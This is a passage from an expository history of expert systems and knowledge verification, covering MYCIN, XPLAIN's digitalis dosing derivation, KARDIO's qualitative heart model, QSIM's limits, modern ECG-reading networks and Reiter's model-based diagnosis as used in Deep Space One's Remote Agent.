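Elicitation was slow and unreliable enough that AI researchers came to call it the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. One cause was the unreliable self-reporting that Rushby had mentioned. In a 1970s experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position as a reason. Clancey saw something similar among physicians. When asked to justify rules they believed and followed, they very often couldn't, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't reporting steps they had consciously taken.

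MYCIN's rules also support Rushby's point about notation. One rule linked a white blood cell count below 2.5 directly to three bacteria that might be causing the infection. A physician would explain that a low count means weakened immunity, which lets bacteria that normally live in the body cause an infection. MYCIN's rules could not label this link as a cause, a definition or a part of something larger. The knowledge base did not even state that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

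Other knowledge was hidden in the order of a rule's conditions. The rule about alcoholism first checked that the patient was over 17, so that MYCIN wouldn't ask about a child's drinking. The rule didn't include the assumption about children behind this check. The order of the rules, however, often meant nothing. MYCIN tried them in the order people had entered them, and this could determine which question a doctor got first.

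As authors added rules one at a time, the meaning of the terms could change. In MYCIN, the term "significant", applied to an organism, came to cover both evidence of infection and whether the sample was free of contamination. The program could still give correct answers, but the rules became harder to understand and change. When Clancey's group reorganised the rules for a successor called NEOMYCIN, it needed many hours with the original authors to work out what they were for, although Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) had written that infectious-disease experts could easily update and correct MYCIN's knowledge.

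The software engineer David Parnas made a broader objection in 1985, while criticising plans to use AI in missile defence. He argued that rules obtained by studying people turn out to be inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate, and that adding a rule for each new failure produces a program whose behaviour is hard to predict. MYCIN's scores show that such rules can still match specialists on average, but an average over ten cases gives little idea of what the program will do in a new one.

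Asking experts for a theory instead of rules doesn't remove the problem, since they may never have put the theory into words either. By 1993 Clancey had rejected the idea that experts have ready-made knowledge in their heads and engineers merely write it down. The MYCIN team had formulated new concepts and causal models, and so had done some medical science of its own.

### XPLAIN's facts and principles

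Digitalis, a drug originally made from foxgloves, strengthens and steadies the heartbeat. The right dose isn't far below a poisonous one, and some patients are more sensitive than others. A group at MIT had hand-written an advice program that allowed for this sensitivity. If the calcium in a patient's blood was above 10, for instance, the program set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75. It could print that step in English, but if a doctor asked why it needed the calcium level, it could only answer that it was checking for sensitivity due to calcium.

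Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, compared this to baking from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The programmer had known why calcium mattered but left the reason out because the program could run without it. To solve this, Swartout had a second program, the Writer, produce the adviser from more general knowledge and record how it did so.

Some of that knowledge is in the domain model, which contains facts about causes. Several concern automaticity, the tendency of parts of the heart other than its natural pacemaker to start setting the pace.

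- More digitalis increases automaticity.
- High calcium in the blood increases automaticity.
- Low potassium in the blood increases automaticity.
- Increased automaticity can cause ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat.

None of these facts tells anyone what to do. Instructions come from the domain principles, which are general enough to apply to many drugs. Each of them has a goal and a method, and may also have a pattern for the Writer to look for among the facts. One principle reads roughly as follows:

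- **Goal:** anticipate the toxicity of a drug.
- **Pattern:** some finding causes a dangerous change that more of the drug also causes.
- **Method:** if the patient has the finding, reduce the dose; otherwise keep it the same.

XPLAIN's domain theory consists of the model and the principles. Most of it is physiology, but the principle is medical common sense about how to act on physiology.

### From a fact to a dosing check

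The Writer turns this theory into a check on the patient's calcium in five steps.

1. It starts with the goal "administer digitalis" and breaks it into smaller goals. One of these is "anticipate digitalis toxicity", which matches the goal of the principle above if the drug is digitalis.
2. It searches the facts for anything that fits the principle's pattern. More digitalis can lead to ventricular fibrillation, and so can high calcium and low potassium, so there are two matches. The Writer also checks that the effects of the finding and the drug at least add up.
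3. It fills in the method for each match. For calcium this gives "if calcium is high, reduce the dose of digitalis; otherwise keep it the same". It does the same for potassium.
4. It works out what to do if a patient has both problems. A further principle lets it run the checks one after the other, so that the second reduces a dose that the first has already reduced. This is allowed only if neither problem causes the other, since the adviser would then be counting one problem twice, and only if having both is worse than having one. Each reduction must also multiply the dose by a number below 1, because repeated subtraction could make the dose negative.
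5. It keeps refining the remaining goals until only built-in operations are left, such as comparing and multiplying.

The finished check on calcium is:

D₂ = 0.8 × D₁ if calcium is above 11, and D₂ = D₁ otherwise

Here D₁ is the dose before the check and D₂ is the dose after it. In Swartout's example the patient's calcium is 13, so a dose of 0.25 falls to 0.20. If the factor for low potassium were also 0.8, a patient with both problems would get 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.16.

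The theory explains only part of this rule. If F stands for the causal facts and P for the principles, then

F ∧ P ⊨ "if calcium is high, reduce the dose"

but neither F nor P determines the 11 or the 0.8. XPLAIN asks the developer for numerical constants while it writes the program. The older adviser had used 10 and 0.75 for the same check, and nothing in the physiology that XPLAIN stores could settle which pair is better. For a drug with such a narrow margin of safety, that is a large gap.

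### How the record answers "why"

As the Writer works, it stores each goal along with the smaller goals that replaced it, the principle it applied and the facts that matched. Swartout calls this record the refinement structure, a tree with "administer digitalis" at the top and the adviser's basic operations at the bottom.

Suppose the adviser prompts the doctor for the patient's potassium level and the doctor types "why". An explanation program finds the current step in the tree and builds an answer from what is stored around it. The answer begins with the goal above the step, which is to anticipate digitalis toxicity. It then gives the reason from the matched facts, that low potassium and digitalis both increase automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation. It ends with the filled-in method, which is to reduce the dose if potassium is low. If the doctor types "why" again when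 the adviser prompts for calcium, the program gives a shorter answer that refers back to potassium.

MYCIN would have explained its advice by showing a rule. XPLAIN can show the reason behind the rule, and because it derives both from the same facts, the explanation stays consistent with what the program does. Programmers had often written explanations in advance and stored them beside their code, but these could become wrong if somebody changed one without the other. XPLAIN can also leave out steps that only keep the computer's records in order. Such steps had made the older adviser's explanations confusing for doctors.

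### One place to correct an error

Corrections become easier too. If a developer adds the fact that damaged heart muscle increases automaticity and runs the Writer again, the adviser gains a third check along with its explanation. The developer doesn't have to find every rule the new fact affects. The principle about toxicity could also apply to other drugs, and much of the model XPLAIN used to anticipate poisoning was useful for recognising it.

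While building the domain model, Swartout also found an error in the older adviser. It treated myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, as another source of sensitivity to digitalis, and multiplied the dose by 0.67. He noticed that myxedema's effect didn't add to the others in the way the principle required. A search of the medical literature showed that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body, but the heart doesn't become more sensitive to it. Myxedema therefore belongs in the part of the program that calculates how fast the drug leaves the body.

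This is good evidence that writing the theory down helps, since the mistake had gone unnoticed in the handwritten program. But the derivation only raised the question, and answering it required the medical literature. If Swartout had entered myxedema as another cause of increased automaticity, the Writer would have produced a check for it and a convincing explanation.

A cardiologist who typed "why" might still spot such a mistake, which is an advantage over a bare rule. Even careful authors get facts wrong. Swartout's description of the heart, for example, places its natural pacemaker in the left atrium instead of the right, though none of the published checks depends on that.

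A principle can also be too crude. XPLAIN's check made the same dose reduction however low the potassium was, while the latest handwritten adviser reduced the dose more when potassium was lower. Other parts of the theory were expert opinion organized more neatly, so XPLAIN still depended on elicitation. To judge whether a patient already had digitalis poisoning, the adviser used three classes of signs that came from cardiologists, giving highly specific signs a weight of 4, moderately specific ones 2 and the rest 1.

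XPLAIN generated only the parts of the adviser that anticipate and assess toxicity. Swartout still had to add the parts that judge whether the drug is helping, adjust the dose in response, gather data and calculate how fast the body removes the drug. He expected this to take a fair amount of programming but to pose no major conceptual difficulty. The Writer searched only for the patterns named in its principles, whereas KARDIO's builders generated diagnostic rules exhaustively by simulating a model of the heart.

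Swartout didn't report a clinical test either. The only user trial he describes was an informal one in 1979, in which medical students and fellows ran the older adviser and asked questions aloud. It helped him decide what kinds of explanation to provide, but it couldn't show whether doctors would prescribe better with XPLAIN's explanations.

### Explainable Expert Systems

Swartout and others continued the work at the University of Southern California in the Explainable Expert Systems project. Neches, Swartout and Moore argued in *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems* that builders' failure to record the knowledge and reasoning behind a design caused both poor explanations and difficult maintenance.

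The new framework could restate a goal when no principle matched it. In the project's final report, *Explainable Expert Systems*, Paris gives the example of a system that advises on Lisp programs. Its goal is to "apply changes that make the program easier to maintain", which no principle covers. The domain model defines such a change as one that replaces a command with a more general one, so the system uses this definition to restate the goal, and then divides it into individual changes. One of these is to replace `setq`, which can assign values only to simple variables, with `setf`, which can also assign them to other kinds of storage location.

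The user could ask "why" about the advice, ask what a term meant, and then type "huh?" to get an example. The system could follow this conversation because it also recorded the purpose of each explanation. Paris calls it the first system to support explanation through dialogue.

Paris concedes that some programmers may not think `setf` makes a program easier to maintain, and says that seeing the reason matters most for them. It shows them exactly which definition they reject, though the system cannot show that the definition is right. Paris also expected the system itself to be easier to maintain, because developers could change the facts or the principles separately and regenerate it, but gives no measurements of time saved or errors avoided.

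The project produced several demonstration-size systems, including a prototype for diagnosing faults in computer networks and another, built with Cedars-Sinai hospital in Los Angeles, to assist cardiologists in intensive care. Paris mentions no clinical test of the cardiology prototype.

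## KARDIO: diagnostic rules generated from a model of the heart

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. In a normal heartbeat, an impulse spreads first through the upper chambers (the atria), producing a small bump on the ECG called the P wave, and then through the lower chambers (the ventricles), producing a tall spike called the QRS complex. Disorders of the heart's rhythm, called arrhythmias, change the shape, rate or timing of these waves. In the early 1980s, researchers and cardiologists in Ljubljana began to build KARDIO, a program meant to list every arrhythmia that could explain a given ECG.

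The KARDIO group started by writing rules by hand. In *An Experiment in Automatic Synthesis of Expert Knowledge through Qualitative Modelling*, Mozetič, Bratko and Lavrač (1983) report that it took about three months, with help from cardiologists, to describe how 26 single arrhythmias appear on an ECG. But a patient can have several arrhythmias at once, and there were more than 100,000 conceivable combinations. Textbooks had no systematic account of them, and the specialists couldn't list them from memory. There was also no simple rule for deriving the ECG of a combination from the ECGs of its parts. The group therefore built a model of the heart and had a program work out the combinations.

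### A network of generators and conductors

The model represents the heart's electrical system as a network with four kinds of component:

- Generators produce impulses. One represents the heart's natural pacemaker, and the others represent places that can start firing by themselves.
- Conductors carry impulses from one part of the heart to another, and may delay or block them.
- Summators combine impulses that reach the same place.
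- Projectors translate impulses into features of the ECG.

The model is qualitative, so it describes an impulse with terms such as "regular" and "between 100 and 250 per minute" instead of a voltage that changes over time. Most medical descriptions of the heart are also qualitative, and a numerical model would need values that doctors can't in practice measure in a patient. The version that Mozetič and colleagues described in 1983 has 62 rules for how the parts produce, carry and combine impulses and how the results appear on the ECG.

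Suppose a patient has atrial tachycardia, in which a spot in the atria fires too fast and takes over from the natural pacemaker. The patient also has a Wenckebach block. Each impulse then takes longer than the last to get from the atria to the ventricles, until one fails to get through and the cycle starts again. The simulation goes roughly like this:

1. The natural pacemaker is quiet, and the atrial generator produces regular impulses at 100 to 250 per minute.
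2. A summator combines the two. Since the pacemaker adds nothing, the atria receive the fast impulses unchanged.
3. The conductor between the atria and the ventricles delays the impulses and drops some of them, so its output is slower and irregular.
4. No other generator is active and the pathways through the ventricles are normal, so the remaining components pass this output on.
5. The projectors produce the ECG. The P waves are fast and have an abnormal shape, because the impulse starts in the wrong place. Some of them have no QRS complex after them. The gap between the P wave and the QRS complex (the PR interval) is too long, and the QRS complexes have a normal shape but come irregularly.

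This doesn't determine the rate of the QRS complexes. If every fourth impulse is lost, the ventricles beat 90 times a minute when the atria beat 120 times, and 150 times when the atria beat 200 times. The model represents these rates only as the ranges 60–100 and 100–250, so it has to allow both ranges for the QRS complexes. A disorder can therefore have several possible ECGs, and different disorders can share the same one.

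### From the model to a table

The states of the full model's parts can combine in 79,380 ways. Most of these combinations make no medical sense, and a set of legality constraints removes them, leaving 2,419 arrhythmias, about 3 per cent of the total. The builders simulated each one and stored the results in a table of 140,966 pairs of arrhythmia and ECG, or about 58 ECGs per arrhythmia.

The table took up more than 5 megabytes, so the group compressed it with a program that learns rules from examples. In 1990 Mozetič, in *Diagnostic Efficiency of Deep and Surface Knowledge in KARDIO*, described the method for a smaller version of the system, with 943 arrhythmias and ten ECG features. The learning program takes one feature at a time and looks for the shortest description of the heart states that can produce each of its values. One of the resulting rules is that if the QRS complex is normal,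 three things must be true:

- The pathways through the ventricles conduct normally.
- The regular ventricular generator is quiet.
- The patient doesn't have Wolff–Parkinson–White syndrome, in which impulses reach the ventricles early by an extra route.

To diagnose a patient, the program applies the rule for each observed feature and keeps the heart states that satisfy all these rules. If the PR interval is too short, for instance, the patient may have Wolff–Parkinson–White syndrome, a related condition called LGL syndrome, or normal conduction with an impulse that starts in an unusual place. If the QRS complex is also normal, the rule above eliminates Wolff–Parkinson–White.

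These rules can be less exact than the table for two reasons. First, the learning program drops any condition it doesn't need to tell its examples apart, so a rule may also cover heart states that aren't in the table. KARDIO removes those states by applying the legality constraints again at the end. Second, the program learns about each feature separately. Suppose a disorder produces either a fast rate with a wide QRS complex or a slow rate with a normal one. A fast rate and a normal QRS complex each fit the disorder, so the rules would accept the disorder for an ECG that has both, though the table does not.

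To put this more generally, let d be a legal disorder and let E be an ECG with features E₁ to E₁₀.

- The table gives d as a diagnosis if it contains the pair (d, E).
- The rules give d if, for each feature Eₖ, the table pairs d with at least one ECG that has that feature.

The rules therefore produce every diagnosis in the table, but they may add others. The rules and the table agree if the table pairs a disorder with a possible ECG whenever each feature of that ECG, taken separately, fits the disorder. According to Mozetič, KARDIO's rules were equivalent to the table once the program had applied the constraints.

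### Speed, size and readability

Mozetič also compared four programs that stored the same knowledge in different ways. Each had to find all possible diagnoses for each of the 3,096 ECGs that the smaller version can produce.

| Form of the knowledge | Space | Average time per ECG |
|---|---|---|
| One-level model | 15 KB | 50.35 s |
| Four-level model | 45 KB | 2.67 s |
| Table | 750 KB | 0.22 s |
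| Compressed rules | 25 KB | 0.55 s |

The one-level model is slow at diagnosis because it is built to derive ECGs from disorders, and diagnosis requires the reverse. Calculating the ECG for a given disorder takes only 0.063 seconds, but to diagnose a patient the program had to try all 943 disorders. Working backwards from the ECG was even slower, at 66.30 seconds, because a summator's output can come from many different pairs of inputs, and the program often discovered only much later that a pair was impossible.

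The four-level model starts with a very crude model of the heart whose only diagnoses are slow, normal and fast rhythm. If the ECG shows a rate above 100, the program picks fast rhythm and then considers only more detailed diagnoses of fast rhythms. This made diagnosis about 20 times faster than with the one-level model, but it still took almost five times as long as with the compressed rules.

Some of the rules were simple and had a clear medical meaning, but many were too complex to understand easily, a drawback that matters more for verification. A cardiologist checking KARDIO would therefore do better to examine the model than the rules, much as Rushby wanted people to examine source code instead of the compiled program.

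Two years later, a better search method removed most of the speed advantage. In *Improving Diagnostic Efficiency in KARDIO*, Mozetič and Pfahringer had the program track which values could still occur together. If the P wave is normal, for example, the impulse must come from the natural pacemaker, so the program can discard the other sources immediately. On a faster computer, the model took 96 milliseconds per ECG with this method and 1,060 without it. The compressed rules took 77, so speed was no longer much of a reason to compile the model for a problem of this size.

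### How far KARDIO is verified

A program generated every entry in the table from the model of the heart, so every entry follows from the model as long as the simulator has no bugs. The domain is also finite, so anyone who doubts the compressed rules can run every ECG through both the rules and the table and compare the answers.

The specification is that KARDIO should find all the arrhythmias that could have caused a given ECG. Relative to the model, the table meets this specification except for arrhythmias that the legality constraints exclude. One constraint in the 1983 version allows two generators to each produce a permanent rhythm only if a complete block separates them. Mozetič and colleagues admitted that some of the excluded combinations are physiologically possible, but said that they don't show on an ordinary ECG and that physicians never consider them. Later constraints also removed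 states that were "medically uninteresting". These choices are sensible for a diagnostic aid, but they are judgements about what doctors need, and KARDIO will never suggest an arrhythmia that someone has wrongly excluded.

The program at least let users see this happen. *KARDIO-E*, a 1985 description of the working system by Lavrač, Bratko and colleagues, explains that a doctor could ask why the program had ruled out a particular arrhythmia. The program then displayed the ECG features that didn't fit, or the constraint that had excluded the arrhythmia in advance.

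In *KARDIO*, a notice published with the software, Mozetič (1992) warned that expert cardiologists did not unanimously agree that the model of the heart was correct.

### What the cardiologists found

Three cardiologists tested an early version, which covered 587 arrhythmias, on 36 cases from clinical practice. They compared its diagnoses with their own and found several deficiencies. The group then corrected the model, added five more single arrhythmias, slightly changed the terms for describing an ECG and generated a new knowledge base, which covered 2,419 arrhythmias. Having the model helped here, because nobody could have revised 140,966 entries by hand with any confidence. But the first knowledge base had also followed from its model, so it took a comparison with clinical cases to expose the errors.

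Two cardiologists then estimated that the improved version would correctly identify about 95 per cent of the rhythm disorders found in routine check-ups, and 75 per cent of those in patients whom family doctors had referred to a specialist. They rated it as equal to a specialist in internal medicine who is highly skilled at reading ECGs but isn't a cardiologist. Bratko, Mozetič and Lavrač (1989) report the same rating in *Kardio*, their book about the project. This is a good result, but the percentages are experts' estimates, and 36 cases can test only a small part of such a large table.

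KARDIO also needed somebody to read the ECG first, because its input was a list of features and not the electrical signal. *Kardio and Calicot* (Fromont, Hernandez and colleagues, 2003) examined how much this mattered by comparing KARDIO's rules for three common rhythms with rules that another system, Calicot, had learned from ECG signals. One of the rhythms was left bundle branch block, a fault in one of the two pathways that carry impulses through the ventricles.

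Fromont and colleagues first tested the rules on artificial ECGs from a different heart simulator, which could supply descriptions as detailed as KARDIO's rules required. KARDIO's rules never wrongly suggested left bundle branch block, while Calicot's did so 705 times. For real recordings, the researchers had to simplify KARDIO's terms, because the rules distinguished a left block from a right one and signal processing couldn't yet do so reliably. KARDIO's rules then wrongly suggested left bundle branch block in 1,432 cases.

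KARDIO's rules also failed to recognise 909 of 1,037 artificial ECGs showing a type of block in which some atrial impulses don't reach the ventricles. Fromont and colleagues attribute this to rare patterns, such as four P waves in a row, that the other simulator produced and neither set of rules covered. So rules that are complete for one model of the heart can miss most of another model's examples of a disorder, and neither model shows which patterns matter in patients.

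### Does compilation lose anything?

Many researchers in the 1980s believed that expert systems would need deep knowledge to solve hard problems. Chandrasekaran and Mittal argued instead that builders could compile everything in a domain theory that bears on diagnosis into a separate diagnostic structure. This structure could then solve every diagnostic problem within its scope efficiently, generally without consulting the theory again. The two researchers had tried to build such a structure in their medical program MDX.

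The most plausible exceptions were cases in which several faults affect one another. McDowell (1991), writing about the diagnosis of chemical processes, thought that a program might need to reason directly from deep knowledge in such cases. But this reasoning can take a lot of computation unless it is restricted, and the systems McDowell reviewed combined it with other methods.

KARDIO is good evidence for Chandrasekaran and Mittal's argument. It was built to handle disorders that interact, and its compiled table contains every diagnosis that the model supports. The table could be complete because the heart model is small. In a larger device, the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable, as in Rushby's circuit example. Mozetič accepted that in many applications a program could simulate only a sample of the cases and would have to generalise to the rest. Some of the resulting rules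 might not follow from the model.

The compiled rules also don't contain the steps between a disorder and its ECG. When a user of the 1983 version wanted an explanation, the program looked up the diagnosis in the table and then ran the model again to show how the disorder would produce the ECG. The group still had to return to the model for problems outside the original scope, such as the five arrhythmias they added later. Chandrasekaran and Mittal's claim seems right for diagnosis within a fixed scope, but people who have to explain or extend a system have good reason to keep its theory.

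### The limits of qualitative simulation

Other researchers wanted to simulate things that change continuously, such as a tank filling with water, without knowing the exact numbers. The best-known program for this is QSIM, by Benjamin Kuipers. Its user describes a system with statements such as "the outflow rises as the level rises", and the program lists the ways the system might behave. Researchers call such a simulator sound if its list includes every behaviour that a system fitting the description could show, and complete if it includes nothing else.

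Kuipers proved in 1986 that QSIM is sound, but also showed that it isn't complete. For a weight bouncing on a frictionless spring, QSIM predicted that the bounces might grow in some cycles and shrink in others, which would violate the conservation of energy. Researchers removed this error by adding a check on energy. They then found several more kinds of spurious prediction and a remedy for each, so it seemed possible that all of them could eventually be eliminated.

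In 2003 Say and Akın proved that no program can do this for every model that users can write in QSIM's language. Yılmaz and Say (2006), in *Causes of Ineradicable Spurious Predictions in Qualitative Simulation*, explain that the proof relies on Hilbert's Tenth Problem. The problem asks for a procedure that can take any polynomial equation and decide whether it has a solution in whole numbers. For example, x² + y² = 25 has one (3 and 4), while x² + y² = 3 has none. Mathematicians have proved that no procedure works for every equation. The argument of Say and Akın runs as follows:

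1. Take any such equation and write a QSIM model that represents it. QSIM's language can express both π and the sine function, and sin(πx) is zero only when x is a whole number.
2. Set up the model so that it contradicts itself if the equation has no solution, and can otherwise behave in at least one way.
3. Suppose a sound and complete simulator existed. It would list at least one behaviour if the equation had a solution, and none if it didn't.
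4. Anyone could then solve Hilbert's Tenth Problem by running the simulator and seeing whether it listed anything. Since that is impossible, no such simulator exists.

A sound simulator therefore has to include some behaviours that can't happen, because it can't rule them out. Yılmaz and Say tried to avoid this by restricting the language, but found that even quite small parts of it cause the same problem. In *Provably Spurious Qualitative Simulation Predictions That Just Won't Go Away*, Taşdemir and Say showed that no single sound simulator can remove even all the provably spurious predictions.

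A sound simulator can still prove that a modelled system can't have a particular disaster, if it lists every possible behaviour and the disaster isn't among them. But a disaster that does appear on the list may be a false alarm, and engineers could waste effort fixing a design that has nothing wrong with it.

The proof doesn't apply to KARDIO. The heart model has a fixed number of parts, each with a short list of possible states, and no continuously varying quantities. Its rules also never loop back on themselves, so one pass through them produces all the ECGs of a disorder. Anyone can therefore always find out whether a disorder can cause a certain ECG by looking in the table. To make this possible, the model reduces the heart to a few descriptive terms. When two impulses overlap, for instance, one rule gives three possible results: a short PR interval, no P wave, or a P wave after the QRS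 complex. The program can list these reliably, but only medical evidence can show whether they all occur in patients.

### ECG readers that learn from data

Most recent programs for reading ECGs contain no model of the heart. They are neural networks trained on large numbers of recordings, so they can work directly from the signal. Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography*, tested one such network, DeepRhythmAI, on recordings from 14,606 patients who had worn a monitor for two weeks on average. Certified technicians analysed the same recordings. Panels of cardiologists then judged a random sample of 5,235 events that the network or the technicians had identified.

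The network detected 98.6 per cent of critical arrhythmias, and the technicians 80.3 per cent. It missed a critical arrhythmia in 3.2 of every 1,000 patients, compared with 44.3 for the technicians. But it raised more false alarms, 12 per 1,000 days of recording compared with 5. Only 27 per cent of its alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, were correct, compared with 68 per cent of the technicians'. The study is far larger than anything the KARDIO group attempted, and it measured performance, whereas KARDIO's cardiologists had estimated it. But because the sample came from events that somebody had flagged, the study couldn't detect arrhythmias that both the network and the technicians missed.

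Developers check these networks mainly by comparing them with cardiologists, and often still have people review the findings. *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)*, the protocol of a screening trial, describes a network cleared by regulators in the United States and Britain. Trained technicians still reviewed its findings before the researchers received a report. In an earlier test, the network scored 0.837 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, compared with 0.780 for the average cardiologist. *A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology* (2026) cautions that these scores come from an internal test set and that independent trials in varied populations are still scarce.

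In *ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark*, Oh, Chung and colleagues (2026) used more than 6,400 cases to test whether language models that can read and explain an ECG combine a network's accuracy with reasons like KARDIO's. They wrote explicit criteria for 17 diagnoses, had three specialists validate them, and used a program to measure which criteria each ECG met. Each model first had to classify the patient as having or not having a certain disorder. It then had to choose the right criteria, determine whether the ECG met them and identify the evidence.

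The models usually gave the right criteria but couldn't find the evidence in the ECG. The best model completed the whole chain without a mistake in only 6.8 per cent of cases from one of the two data sources, and in 11.3 per cent on a more lenient measure. The models date from early 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had trained one of the models, ECG-R1, on explanations built from measured features, along with the thresholds and diagnostic logic in a medical monograph. In the test by Oh and colleagues, its better version gave the right initial diagnosis in 86 per cent of the cases from that source but completed the chain in only 6.4 per cent. Training a model on text derived from a theory evidently doesn't ensure that its answers follow from the theory.

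Systems that learn to read ECGs from data can, however, find things that no existing theory contains. Patient Care Online (2026) reported on a study in *Nature* in which a neural network led researchers to a previously undescribed sign of sudden cardiac death risk, a slurring at the end of one of the QRS complex's peaks. KARDIO's builders couldn't have generated a rule about this sign, because their model had no term for it. Doctors can now look for the slurring themselves, but they will need further studies and randomised trials before they can rely on the network in practice.

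## Deep Space One: diagnosis from a spacecraft's design, checked by machine

Unlike KARDIO's builders, a spacecraft's builders can write a domain theory from their own design, which is why Rushby thought machines were good candidates for deep models. In May 1999, NASA put a program that worked from such theories in charge of the spacecraft Deep Space One. The program reasoned from its models during the flight, whereas KARDIO looked up answers its builders had generated in advance.

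### Reiter's definition of a diagnosis

The computer scientist Raymond Reiter had already defined diagnosis from a machine's design in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (1987), which contrasted it with diagnosis from experience, as in MYCIN. A program that works from the design has only a description of the machine and some observations of its behavior, with no rules of thumb about which parts usually fail.

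The description states how each component behaves unless it is abnormal. For a multiplier m, it might contain:

if m is not abnormal, then out(m) = in₁(m) × in₂(m)

This leaves open what a broken multiplier does. Let SD be the system description, OBS the observations, and AB(c) the statement that component c is abnormal. If SD and OBS contradict the assumption that every component works, something must be broken. Reiter defined a diagnosis as a minimal set Δ of components for which

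SD ∪ OBS ∪ {AB(c) : c is in Δ} ∪ {¬AB(c) : c is not in Δ}

is consistent. In other words, the contradiction disappears if the components in Δ are broken and all the others work, but not if only some of those in Δ are broken. Without the word "minimal", anyone could explain any fault by declaring the whole machine broken.

The standard example is a circuit with three multipliers and two adders:

- M1, M2 and M3 each multiply 3 by 2.
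- A1 adds the outputs of M1 and M2.
- A2 adds the outputs of M2 and M3.

Both adders should output 12. Suppose that A1 outputs 10 and A2 outputs 12.

Trying every combination of broken parts soon becomes impractical, as in Rushby's circuit example, so Reiter used conflict sets, an idea from Johan de Kleer. A conflict set is a group of components that can't all be working, given the observations. This circuit has two minimal ones:

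- {A1, M1, M2}: if M1 and M2 work, A1 receives 6 and 6. If A1 works too, it should output 12, but it outputs 10.
- {A1, A2, M1, M3}: if M1 and A1 work, A1's output of 10 means that M2 is supplying 4. If M3 works, it supplies 6, so a working A2 should output 4 + 6 = 10, but it outputs 12.

At least one component in each conflict set must be broken. A hitting set is a set that includes at least one member of every conflict set, and Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets. A1 and M1 each belong to both conflict sets, so either is a diagnosis by itself. M2 belongs only to the first, so it needs a partner from the second. This gives four diagnoses:

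| Diagnosis | What the broken parts would be doing |
|---|---|
| {A1} | A1 adds 6 and 6 and outputs 10. |
| {M1} | M1 outputs 4. |
| {A2, M2} | M2 outputs 4, and A2 adds 4 and 6 and outputs 12. |
| {M2, M3} | M2 outputs 4 and M3 outputs 8. |

An engineer can narrow these down by measuring M2's output. If it is 6, only the first two remain, and if it is 4, only the last two. Before measuring anything, most engineers would suspect A1 or M1, because components normally fail independently, which makes two failures at once less likely than one. Reiter made the same point, but it is an assumption about how components fail and doesn't follow from the circuit's design.

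Reiter also gave a procedure for finding the diagnoses. It uses a theorem prover, a program that draws logical conclusions, to find one conflict set at a time, and builds the hitting sets from them, starting with single faults. Reiter put the word "algorithm" in quotation marks because testing a description for consistency is undecidable in general, though not for digital circuits. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson later found that the procedure could miss some diagnoses, and published a corrected version with a proof.

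If the procedure and theorem prover are correct, the diagnoses follow from the description by definition, but the description can still be wrong about the machine. In the circuit's description, A1 always receives whatever M1 sends. If a damaged wire between them turns M1's 6 into a 4, the program will diagnose a fault in M1 or A1, and an engineer could replace both without fixing the problem. The remedy is to list the wire as a component that can fail, but whoever writes the description has to anticipate that failure.

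### The three parts of Remote Agent

Deep Space One launched in October 1998 to try out new technology, including an ion engine and a program called Remote Agent. NASA's Ames Research Center and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had developed Remote Agent so that controllers could give a spacecraft general goals instead of long lists of timed commands. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000), in *Remote Agent Experiment*, describe its three parts:

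- The planner turns goals into a schedule. One goal for Deep Space One was to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. The schedule has to respect constraints in the planner's model, such as not taking pictures while the engine is running.
- The executive breaks each task in the schedule down into commands and sends them to the spacecraft's ordinary flight software.
- Livingstone works out what condition the hardware is in and suggests repairs.

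Each part consists of a general reasoning program and a model of the spacecraft, much like an inference engine and a knowledge base. Another mission could keep the reasoning programs and replace the models.

Livingstone's model lists the modes each component can be in and what each mode implies. A valve, for instance, can be open, closed, stuck open or stuck closed, and nothing flows through it when it is closed. Quantities have only a few possible values, such as "low", "nominal" and "high". Most components also have an "unknown" mode, which is compatible with any behaviour and so covers failures that nobody foresaw.

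Suppose the executive orders a switch to turn off.

1. Livingstone receives a copy of the command and predicts from its model that the current will drop to zero.
2. A sensor reports 0.3 amps, which contradicts the prediction.
3. Livingstone searches for the most likely combination of modes that fits all the readings. The switch may still be on, or the current sensor may be faulty. A second sensor, which reports the switch's position, can help to settle this.
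4. If the switch is still on, Livingstone uses the same model to find the cheapest repair, which may be to send the command again.

The search relies on conflict sets, following a method that de Kleer and Brian Williams published in the same year as Reiter's theory.

Livingstone can sometimes choose the right repair without narrowing the fault to one cause. If the spacecraft drifts out of position, the program may infer that one of two thruster valves is stuck closed, but not which one. It can still recommend a different way of controlling the thrusters that works in either case.

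Bernard and colleagues say that Livingstone's search is sound and complete, which guarantees that it covers the faults its models allow. As with KARDIO's table, this guarantee depends on how accurate the model is, so researchers at NASA looked for ways to check Livingstone's models by machine.

### Model checking a knowledge base

Model checking automatically searches every state that a formal model can reach, looking for violations of a stated property. A test follows only one path through those states. Pecheur and Simmons's *From Livingstone to SMV* describes a program that translated Livingstone's models for SMV, a model checker from Carnegie Mellon University. Translating this kind of model by hand had typically taken experts weeks or months. The program also translated any violation SMV found back into Livingstone's terms, so spacecraft engineers didn't have to learn SMV's language.

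The translated model of a valve includes, in effect, these two statements:

- If the valve is closed, the flow is off.
- If the valve is closed and receives a command to open, then at the next step it is either open or in one of its failure modes.

Pecheur and Simmons checked whether the Deep Space One models were consistent. A model would be inconsistent if, for example, it contained the second statement above and another that a closed valve without power stays closed. If the valve received a command to open while the power was off, the model would require it to be open and closed at the same time. Pecheur and Simmons also checked whether the models were complete, meaning that they always specified what a component does next, and whether each component could get into each of its modes.

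The first two checks resemble Preece's checks for conflicting and missing rules, but SMV applied them to the domain theory itself and to every situation that could arise in it. SMV found several minor bugs in the Deep Space One models, which engineers had already tested extensively.

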